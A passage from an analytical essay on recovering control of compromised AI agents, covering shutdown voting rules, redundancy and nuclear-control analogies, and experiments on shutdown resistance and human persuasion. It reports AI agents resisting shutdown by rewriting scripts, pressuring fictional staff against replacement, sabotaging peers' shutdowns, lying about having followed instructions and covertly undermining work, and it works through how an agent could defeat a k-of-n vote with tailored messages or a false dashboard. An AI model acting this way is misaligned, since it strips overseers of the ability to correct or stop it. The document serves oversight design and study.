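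In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that both extremes in the last rows of the table might have a use. Some systems might need every overseer's consent before a shutdown, while others might let any one overseer order it. They draw a comparison with a hiring committee, which typically rejects a candidate if one member strongly objects, because the objection may point to a wider problem. Giving each party some control over a shared system may also keep them all willing to support it.

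Their main worry about unilateral control is that overseers who disagree about whether the system is working will stop it so often that it becomes useless. At the rates in the table, seven people with unilateral control would stop a sound agent in 30% of the cases they considered. Critch and Krueger also warn that a malicious person could use the threat of shutdown as leverage if people's welfare depended on the system. They would reserve the power for trustworthy institutions and make it revocable, but an agent might then get rid of its most vigilant overseer by making her look untrustworthy. Critch and Krueger also conclude that people have reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm.

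A group that needs three of its seven members to agree is also more likely to start recovery than a single operator only if each member's chance of acting stays above about 26%. If an agent's influence lowers everyone's chance from 70% to 50%, the group still starts recovery 77% of the time. If it lowers everyone's chance to 20%, the group starts recovery only 15% of the time, compared with 20% for a single operator.

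### When everyone sees the same false picture

The operators in the table make their mistakes independently. In a common-cause failure, one event makes several people or safeguards fail together. For example, an agent that alters the dashboard all seven operators read can mislead them all at once.

Suppose that a false picture also disables the whole group in 20% of compromises. A three-of-seven rule then succeeds in 0.8 × 97.1% = 77.7% of them, and adding members cannot raise this above 80%. An either-of-two rule already reaches 72.8%, so the extra people contribute little. Reducing the share of cases with a false picture from 20% to 10% raises the three-of-seven success rate to 87.4%.

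Separate evidence can raise the recovery rate above the ceiling, but how much it helps depends on how many votes are required. Suppose four of the seven operators stop using the dashboard and read a network monitor that the agent cannot influence. If the monitor is always right, recovery succeeds in 90.7% of compromises. If the monitor also misleads its readers 20% of the time, independently of the dashboard, the figure falls to 78.1%, hardly better than before. This is because when one source fails, all three required votes must come from the three or four people who read the other. If only two votes were required, recovery would succeed 91% of the time with the same two imperfect sources, but false recovery would rise from 0.4% to 4.4%.

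Voting also offers less protection against the kind of persuasion that Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse when the operators share a report. In the earlier illustration, the agent could avoid recovery in at most 3/7 (43%) of compromises when facing a rational operator. Seven such operators reading the same report would all react alike, so the voting rule would make no difference. If their thresholds differ, the agent has to reassure the third most suspicious member under a three-of-seven rule, but only the fifth most suspicious under a five-of-seven rule.

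The agent can escape recovery more often by sending each operator a separate message, provided that the operators do not compare messages. To block a three-of-seven rule, it has to reassure only five of them. In 60% of compromises, it tells five randomly chosen operators "all clear" and the other two "alarm". In the remaining 40%, it tells everyone "alarm". Each operator then receives an "all clear" in 0.6 × 5/7 = 3/7 of compromises, which is just rare enough for her to believe it. The agent escapes recovery in 60% of compromises instead of 43%.

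Under a five-of-seven rule, the agent needs to reassure only three operators at a time, and it can do so in every compromise without reassuring any one operator in more than 3/7 of them. Four of the seven see an alarm each time, but recovery never starts. This assumes that each operator votes on her own message alone and does not consider what it would mean if her vote decided the matter. Two alarms beside five reassurances would give the agent away, so the operators should compare their messages before they vote.

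### Whether more people can mean less security

Engineers call the use of spare components redundancy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted to protect nuclear facilities by adding guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

The first of Sagan's three reasons is common-mode error, also called common-cause failure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas by simulation, and an earlier version of that work explains common-mode error with aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but any engine can catch fire and bring down the aircraft, so at some point another engine adds more danger than it removes. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who works for the attackers. In a recovery group,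 each new member is another credential holder whom an agent or attacker might win over.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking. People make less effort when they expect somebody else to act, and they may take their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks.

Shirking can make a group less reliable than a single operator. An operator with sole responsibility acts in 70% of compromises. Seven operators under a three-of-seven rule do worse than that if the presence of colleagues lowers each one's chance of acting below about 46%. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the effect is that strong.

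Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, presses this objection. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards together are 84% effective and five are only 56% effective. Bunn instead multiplies everybody's effectiveness by 85% for each added guard. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and falls only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 95%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well past fifteen guards. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think the guards useless.

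A larger force can also make each member more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and Bunn argues that reinforcements might persuade them to stay. Against three attackers, one traitor would be disastrous in a force of five but would matter much less in a force of twenty. A facility also needs enough staff to require that two people be present for every critical task.

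Bunn nonetheless agrees with Sagan that planners should not treat guards as independent backups. He adds other reasons for concern, including tired guards on longer shifts and hurried background checks. He would look for an answer in mock attacks, in which guards and pretend attackers fight with harmless weapons. An organization could run a similar test by simulating a compromised agent and counting the votes to stop it. Bunn notes that guards may shirk less than usual when they know they are being tested. The same may be true of voters, so the results might make the group look more reliable than it is.

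Other replies question the comparison itself. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considers redundancy of little relevance to guarding nuclear plants. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubts it partly because one guard, unlike a spare component, cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same is true of one voter under a three-of-seven rule, but not of seven operators who can each start recovery alone.

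Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to the next and failures with a common outside cause. Both kinds can defeat a recovery group. A false dashboard is an outside cause, and the remedy is separate evidence. A failure spreads when a respected colleague accepts the agent's story and persuades the others. Operators can limit this by comparing the raw messages first, as before, but voting before they exchange opinions.

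Ghaffarzadegan's simulations support two of Sagan's three reasons. Security first improved as managers hired more guards, then declined because the managers could no longer supervise everyone. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. Ghaffarzadegan built the model largely on Sagan's hypotheses and had little real data to set the numbers, so the results show how such a decline could happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

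### Always available, never misused

Nuclear planners have faced a similar trade-off for decades. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes the always/never dilemma, in which political leaders want nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without authority. Many measures that serve one demand endanger the other. American leaders also wanted unusually strict civilian control, which could make both demands harder to meet.

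One American answer was pre-delegation, in which the president authorizes commanders in advance to use the weapons under stated conditions. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. An enemy could then not prevent the weapons' use by killing the president or cutting his communications. But such a commander must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, and can therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized to subordinates. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of "never". Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that delegating early in a crisis endangers strategic stability.

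A company can pre-delegate recovery by letting the engineer on duty stop an agent if she cannot reach her manager within, say, ten minutes. She can then trigger recovery alone, so an attacker who deceives her can cause a false recovery. The damage would usually be some downtime and lost work, and the company could repair most of it the next day, whereas nobody could repair the damage from a nuclear launch. Rules designed to prevent a wrongful launch are therefore a poor model for the recovery trigger, where failure to act is usually the greater danger. They suit the restart much better. The Guillotine proposal follows the same logic, with a low threshold for tightening restrictions and a high one for relaxing them.

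Having to choose between full recovery and nothing may be part of the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes a president who has minutes to respond to a reported attack, and argues that both catastrophic mistakes become more likely if the only options seem to be launching immediately or doing nothing. For an AI agent, a middle option could be to let one operator order a short pause while the others decide whether to restore the system. A pause is less disruptive than a restore, so the company can tolerate more unnecessary pauses.

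### Making recovery the default

Under recovery by default, people's failure to act starts recovery instead of letting the agent continue. Critch and Krueger give a very simple example of shared control, a program that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. Recovery by default requires such approval repeatedly. Suppose that an agent may continue only if five of seven operators renew their approval every day. Three missing renewals start recovery, just as three votes did under the ordinary trigger, but now absent and undecided people count towards recovery.

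How much a renewal requirement helps depends on why operators fail. Suppose that 20 points of the 30% failure rate come from absence or indecision and 10 from a mistaken belief that all is well. A single operator who has to renew her approval then withholds it in 90% of compromises, whereas one who has to start recovery does so in 70%. For seven people with independent errors, requiring renewal raises the success rate from 97.1% to 99.98%.

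This requirement can trigger needless recoveries of sound agents. If each operator is absent on 5% of days, independently of the others, fewer than five renew on about 0.4% of days. Over 365 days, the chance of at least one needless recovery is 1 − 0.99624³⁶⁵, or about 75%. Holidays and network outages keep several people away at once, so the real figure could be higher.

The organization can reduce the yearly chance that absences alone block a renewal. Appointing deputies to cut the absence rate to 2% lowers it to about 9%. Requiring four renewals instead of five lowers it to about 7%, but an agent can then keep running despite three refusals. Weekly renewal lowers it to about 18%, but gives a compromised agent up to a week before the next check. Even a day may be far too long if an agent is copying customer records, so the operators still need a trigger they can use at any hour.

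Renewal also does not protect against a false picture that all the operators share. If all seven read a dashboard on which the agent looks sound, all seven renew, and the 80% ceiling does not change. If the renewal time is fixed, the agent also knows when it has to look sound.

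## Experiments on AI agents told that they will be stopped

How an agent behaves when people try to stop it partly determines whether it would take advantage of a fixed renewal time or a shared dashboard. Several research groups have tested this behavior by announcing or ordering an AI agent's shutdown and recording what the agent does next.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out two older definitions that distinguish obeying an order to stop from not interfering with the people who give it. Nate Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tolerate being turned off and, as a separate requirement, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers. Elliott Thornley wanted agents that shut down when somebody presses the button and do not try to prevent or cause the pressing. An agent could obey every order to stop and still work to make sure that nobody gives one. Most of the experiments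 measure obedience, but an unalterable recovery mechanism already enforces that, so the agent's effect on the people who give the order matters more.

### The first tests

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models a series of problems to solve and warned them that a shutdown might interrupt the work. The models had enough access to rewrite the script that carried out the shutdown, and some did. The team then asked models to repeat their instructions and explain what they had done. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes many cases in which a model acknowledged the sabotage and justified it by the need to finish. One model claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown when it had been instructed to do the opposite. The report attributes this claim to lying or hallucination.

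In one version, the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* repeated this version with o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% of 1,000 runs that Palisade had reported. With only 100 runs, the true rate in the repeat could plausibly be between 8% and 22%, so BlueDot does not find the difference surprising.

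In the other well-known study from 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Sonnet 3.6 oversaw the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Anthropic then extended the test to 16 models from several developers. According to Lawfare, each model learned that a company had bought it to work as an email agent, received a harmless goal such as promoting American manufacturing, and could read the company's archive and send messages. Models that faced replacement pressured a person at the firm to prevent it. Lawfare reports that the most powerful models attempted crimes in a very high share of cases, at least when they had reason to think that ethical alternatives would fail. Because the person was fictional, the study doesn't show whether a real manager would have given in.

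### Stop orders in the middle of ordinary work

The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and both teams built their scenarios around the shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead tested later models on interruptions to ordinary work. They used recordings of agents fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), doing hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and helping real developers (SWE-chat). They cut each recording at a chosen point, inserted a message and had the model under test produce the next step from the shortened record. The commands that the models proposed never ran.

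One of the six messages was a simple request to stop. Four others cited a human overseer's emergency halt, a production failure that needed the computing resources, a shutdown signal, and a budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) that was 95% used. The sixth gave no order but said that the team requesting the work had cancelled it and would not use the changes.

An agent has good reason to distrust a message that appears while it is working, because attackers can plant one. Biyani and colleagues therefore named a trusted operator in the agent's instructions, identified by a cryptographic key, and listed four possible replies: stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the message's signature. The check was optional, and the agent still had to decide what to do after seeing the result. They counted stopping as compliance, whether or not the agent had asked for a check, and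 postponing, refusing or continuing the task as non-compliance.

Seven models were tested on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with each of six messages sent at each of ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. Non-compliance averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but varied widely between models. The table also covers two smaller experiments without a signature check. In one, the same messages arrived as plain text. In the other, the team hid the overseer's halt message in files and query results the agent read while working, so the right response was to ignore it.

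| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Planted orders obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
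| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1 |

When a check was available, four of the seven models almost always stopped. Some combinations of model, setting and message still had worse results than the averages. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, and Kimi failed to comply with 7.4% of the messages about a production failure.

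Some agents checked the signature, learned that the message was genuine and continued anyway. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. Non-compliance was rare, so they were less than 1% of all tests in each setting. They are still the most troubling part of the result, because doubt about the sender cannot explain them.

Without the check, the models had to guess who was writing. Gemini usually stopped for genuine messages but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 obeyed only one planted order but failed to comply with 23% of genuine messages on Terminal-Bench. Once it could check, it complied with all of them. Much of what looked like resistance in Fable 5 may therefore have been caution about the source, although in the version with the check the agent was also told explicitly that stopping was an option. Regenscheid's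 rule for firmware was that malware must not be able to activate a manual trigger or block it. An unsigned order in plain text fails the first requirement with some models and the second with others.

### The reasons agents gave

A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they stated. The figures are percentages of the non-compliant responses in each setting.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
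|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but replies "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Biyani and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reason does not establish why it acted. Most of the suspicious responses on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few of them used the check that would have settled the matter. When told that its budget was almost used up, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

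On both benchmarks, non-compliance varied with the timing of the message. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% when the message came near the start of a recording to 1.2% when it came near the end, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Claims that the work was nearly done also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because its responses expressed less suspicion later in the recording.

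### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

Two weeks before ShutdownMod, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, in which the agent under test can interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Financial Express reports that the team tested 17 models and found sabotage in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. If the controls were well chosen, the gap of about 30 percentage points measures the effect better than the 38.3% figure.

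Unlike the Palisade experiment, the study gave the agents no work that a shutdown would interrupt. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents only had to explore their environment. The Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants the right to self-defence") describes agents ordered to shut down another system. The two accounts may refer to different conditions, because etailment also mentions a version in which the task itself set off the shutdown. Agents interfered by changing shutdown scripts or deleting files. One called the shutdown attempted murder, on the grounds that the other system would lose data tied to its identity and memory. The researchers stressed that this behaviour does not mean the agents are conscious.

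Sabotage increased with the number of agents and with how final the shutdown appeared. It was less common when the target was an unfamiliar agent. An explicit ban reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably across all the models. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost ended it, but sabotage returned when the task triggered the shutdown.

The 38.3% rate is compatible with the low rates in ShutdownMod because the experiments differed. Biyani and colleagues sent an order to the agent itself in the middle of a job, with a fixed list of replies. Knecht and colleagues gave agents little else to do and left a mechanism within their reach. Financial Express rightly cautions that the study does not show agents defeating a properly designed shutdown mechanism in the real world.

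An unalterable mechanism removes the scripts and files that these agents tampered with. It does not help if a company relies on one agent to raise the alarm about another, because the watcher could keep quiet. This is the kind of delegation that etailment identifies as the danger. For the same reason, it would be unwise to give AI agents votes under a *k*-of-*n* rule. Several copies of one model might all side with the agent in question, a common-cause failure among the voters.

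### How much evidence there is for each kind of resistance

Refusing or ignoring an order is by far the best-documented behavior. Tens of thousands of tests cover models from several developers, in both real work and invented scenarios. They show that the behavior is uncommon in most current models when the order is verifiable, but that its frequency varies sharply between settings.

There is much less research on how agents might influence their operators. The fictional-firm experiment is still the clearest demonstration, and it tested older models. ShutdownMod could not detect influence, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that talked its operator out of sending a shutdown order would score as perfectly compliant. Researchers have begun to define the behaviour precisely enough to score it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*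 (2026) looks for cases where a user is thinking of retiring an AI system and the model tries to avoid the shutdown by raising practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of the transition or the loss of institutional memory. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes pleading, playing on guilt, and enlisting the user to argue against the decision.

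The narrower definition shows why influence is hard to measure. Moving to a new system can be risky, and a sound agent ought to mention it, so a judge who sees one reply cannot easily tell useful advice from self-protection. It would be more informative to compare the same model's advice on retiring itself with its advice on retiring an unrelated product that carries the same risks. A consistent difference between the two would be hard to explain as diligence. Experiments on people would be needed to learn whether a model's arguments against its own retirement would sway an operator.

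Some agents in the Knecht study discussed how to escape notice. In a 2026 follow-up by Anthropic, set in an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly undermined its assigned work and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it. In ShutdownMod, however, Gemini was among the models that nearly always stopped when told to. Obedience to a stop order is evidently a poor guide to what a model will hide, so a company that screened models only for obedience could choose one that conceals its actions.

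Preemptive action has the least evidence in the form that matters here, where an agent brings its other plans forward because it expects to be stopped. The Palisade models and the agents in the Knecht study acted before the shutdown took effect, but only by tampering with the mechanism. ShutdownMod could not show an agent bringing its plans forward, since its messages arrive without warning. Kimi's hurry to apply a fix is similar but harmless. A proper test would vary how likely the agent thinks recovery is and measure how soon it acts, which would also test the simple model of early action.

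### Unfinished work or self-preservation

The details of ShutdownMod mostly point to persistence in finishing the task rather than the survival drive that many people see in these results. The cancellation notice led to the least non-compliance in all three settings, although it was the only one of the six messages that did not tell the agent to stop. That fits, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. When the Palisade models were open about what they had done, they also gave finishing the task as the reason.

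The Knecht study is harder to explain this way. Its agents interfered even though they had no work to protect, and they did so more often when the shutdown looked final than when it looked routine. They may have been acting out a familiar story about loyal comrades, which would fit both that difference and the talk of murder. We can't tell from the press accounts whether they were doing this or had a real preference for keeping a partner running.

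An agent can obstruct recovery even if it has no interest in its own survival. An attacker who plants an instruction gives the agent a task, and an agent that insists on finishing what it started will insist on finishing that task too. The agent's motive for resisting does affect the remedy, because a cancellation notice may stop an agent that cares about its task but have no effect on one with other aims. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that appeared in the agent's instructions, and they note that an agent pursuing aims it acquired in training might resist more.

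Ambiguous instructions account for another part of the results. An agent told to finish a job and then told to stop has to reconcile two orders. Palisade stated which order took priority, but o4-mini still resisted in a substantial minority of runs. According to BlueDot, Palisade saw more resistance when this statement was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. In ShutdownMod, nearly a fifth of the non-compliance on SWE-chat came from agents that agreed to stop and then picked the wrong reply. Excluding those cases lowers the non-compliance rate there from 1.4% to about 1.1%. But misunderstanding explains little when an agent has verified an order to stop and writes that the task comes first.

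### Staged scenes and suspected tests

Critics of the fictional-firm study object that Anthropic arranged events so that misconduct looked like the agent's only way to succeed. This is a fair reason not to treat the study's rates as forecasts. Ordinary office work seldom presents such a choice, and in ShutdownMod's recorded developer sessions, which were unscripted, four of the seven models complied every time. However, an attacker who can put text in front of an agent can script such a scenario. Agents have also circumvented controls outside shutdown tests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), for example, recounts that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

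Models may also recognize the test, and this situational awareness would distort the experiments meant to study it. A model that suspects it is being evaluated might behave better than usual, which would make the measured rates of misbehavior too low, or it might rebel because it thinks the test expects it to, which would make them too high.

To see how obvious their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the inserted message and 0.79 with it, while the benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 throughout. The same judges gave genuine deployment transcripts an average of 0.81, so by this measure the interrupted SWE-chat sessions looked about as natural as real use. These scores don't measure what the tested models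 themselves inferred.

Non-compliance was most common in Terminal-Bench, whose transcripts were the easiest to recognize as tests, which suggests that suspicion did not strongly suppress it. Within SWE-chat, the average suspicion score fell from 0.85 for early interruptions to 0.74 for late ones, while non-compliance stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. This is only weak evidence, because the interfaces differed and because Qwen's non-compliance rate fell over the session while Kimi's and DeepSeek's rose. It agrees with the title of another paper by Knecht and Hagendorff, written with Lucas Florin, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), which is listed on the University of Stuttgart's page on Thilo Hagendorff. A more capable agent might still behave well only in tests it recognizes and in real situations that resemble them.

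### From a stop order to a power switch

In ShutdownMod, the agent had to carry out the stop order itself, whereas a management controller that cuts the power does not need the agent's cooperation. None of these percentages is therefore a failure rate for an unalterable mechanism. For a company that owns such a controller, Qwen's 11.7% on Terminal-Bench means that somebody would have to use the controller after about 117 of every thousand stop orders.

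An operator would also have to notice that the agent had not stopped. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant agents continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents did the same even with the check, so an alarm triggered only by explicit refusals would miss them. ShutdownMod counts a reply of "stop" as compliance, but Biyani and colleagues note that such a reply does not establish that the process has ended for good. Operators therefore need to confirm a stop from the machine and the network, by means that the agent does not control.

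An ignored order can also serve as evidence about the agent, and how much it says depends on the model. Suppose an operator thinks it 5% likely that an agent is compromised, and that a compromised agent would ignore a stop order half the time, which is an invented figure. If the tested models stand for sound agents, GPT-5.6-Sol ignores 0.3% of orders on work like Terminal-Bench, and an ignored order raises the probability of compromise to

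0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.003) ≈ 90%.

For Qwen, at 11.7%, the same calculation gives about 18%. An operator with a 50% threshold would start recovery in the first case but not in the second, while one with a 10% threshold would start it in both. Companies could measure this rate for their own agents by occasionally interrupting them during normal work.

Unlike a power cut, a stop order warns the agent. A sound agent can then save its work and leave its files in order, but a compromised agent gets time to act before it is switched off. It makes sense to ask first for routine stops, but an operator who suspects a compromise would do better to use the controller without notice and accept the lost work.

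## Experiments on people: persuasion, hesitation and misplaced trust

An operator who becomes suspicious of an agent can cut its power without warning, but she may well talk to it first or read its account of its actions. The danger of doing so depends on how people respond to what an AI tells them. Researchers have studied these responses in work on political opinions, charitable giving, laboratory robots, companion chatbots and coding assistants.

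Experiments on political persuasion and laboratory robots are only indirect evidence about recovery. An operator is trained and may work from a written trigger, a rule for when to start recovery. She may have little contact with the agent, and she can usually ask a colleague.

### Conversations that change opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

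| Persuader | Number of people | Preparation | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
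| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further sessions of four hours | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. When they returned, the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

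Speed seems to explain most of that lead. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

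Suppose the engineer on the Friday night shift asks the agent why it is sending data to an outside address, and over a few messages it gives her 37 reasons. At a minute each, she would need more than half an hour to check them, and the transfer would continue while she did. The limit on persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model applies to an operator who discounts reports from a doubtful source, but the participants here discounted false claims very little. However, they had no particular reason to distrust their partner, while the engineer has reason to distrust the agent because she has just received an alarm.

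A company could limit its agents to short, slow messages when they address an operator. This would remove the AI's advantage over skilled people, but the AI would still have influence, because the slowed AI persuaded about as well as a coached champion.

For recovery, the comparison with the control group matters more than the comparison with the debaters, because it shows whether hearing from the agent makes a difference at all. The 13 points measure a change in opinions about policy, so they do not translate directly to an operator's suspicion of compromise. If a conversation did lower her estimate of the chance of compromise by that much, from 60% to 47%, it would fall below a 50% threshold for acting but stay far above a 10% one.

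The operator's knowledge of the system might protect her a little. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is weak evidence about engineers, because it measures the AI's lead rather than its whole effect and because knowledge of a policy differs from knowledge of a network.

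### From opinions to money

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and decided after the conversation how much of it to give to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Recovery is a yes-or-no decision, so the more relevant figure is the share of people who gave anything. By that measure the AI led the canvassers by only 6 percentage points, though it also obtained larger gifts from those who gave. The stake was also small, at a pound. An engineer who lets an agent talk her out of recovery may have to explain a data leak to her employer, which should make her more careful than someone giving away part of a bonus.

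The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The fading of persuasive effects does not protect an operator who must decide within minutes. It matters more for an agent that works beside the same people for a year, because the agent would have to keep persuading them and would have many chances to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. They also note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that people may respond differently to somebody they know and trust. In a company, that could favour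 either the engineer's colleague or an agent she has relied on every day.

There is little evidence on whether warnings make people harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But the label only identified the author as an AI, while an operator may know that this particular agent has just set off an alarm. Each conversation also had only one persuader, whereas the operator can phone someone who will argue for stopping the agent.

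### Robots that ask to stay on

An agent could also appeal to an operator's sympathy. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played a colour-guessing game for eight minutes with a small robot that had an expressive face. They knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter ordered them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on.

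All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These averages come from groups of eight and eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat them with great care.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) added the comparison that Bartneck's experiment lacked, a robot that did not object. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch Nao off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot pleaded with them not to and said it was scared.

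Thirteen of 43 people left a pleading robot on, compared with 1 of 42 who had a silent one. Those who switched the robot off hesitated for 10.0 seconds if it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Of the 14 people who left a robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will.

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) came closer to testing a written trigger by instructing 106 students before the task to switch Nao off once they had finished. When the students reached for the button, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to switch it off, and 35 of them left it on.

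| Experiment | What participants were to do | Left the robot on after its plea |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off, on an order given at that moment | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Switch it off if they liked | 13 of 43 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off, on an order given before the task | 35 of 106 |

People obeyed an order given at the moment of decision, but a third set aside an order given earlier. The experiments used different robots and pleas, and Őrsi and colleagues also counted people who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do, so the timing of the order may not explain the difference. If it does, operators may be more likely to follow a manager's phone call at the moment of decision than a written recovery trigger set in advance. The hesitant students in the Őrsi experiment turned the robot off once the experimenter assured them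 it was safe, which suggests that brief reassurance from a colleague could also help a hesitant operator.

Students who had supervised Nao were about as likely to leave it on as those who had worked with it as equals, although supervisors who refused its request did so faster. People's attitudes toward robots made more difference than their role. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, those with strongly negative views of robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whether or not it objected.

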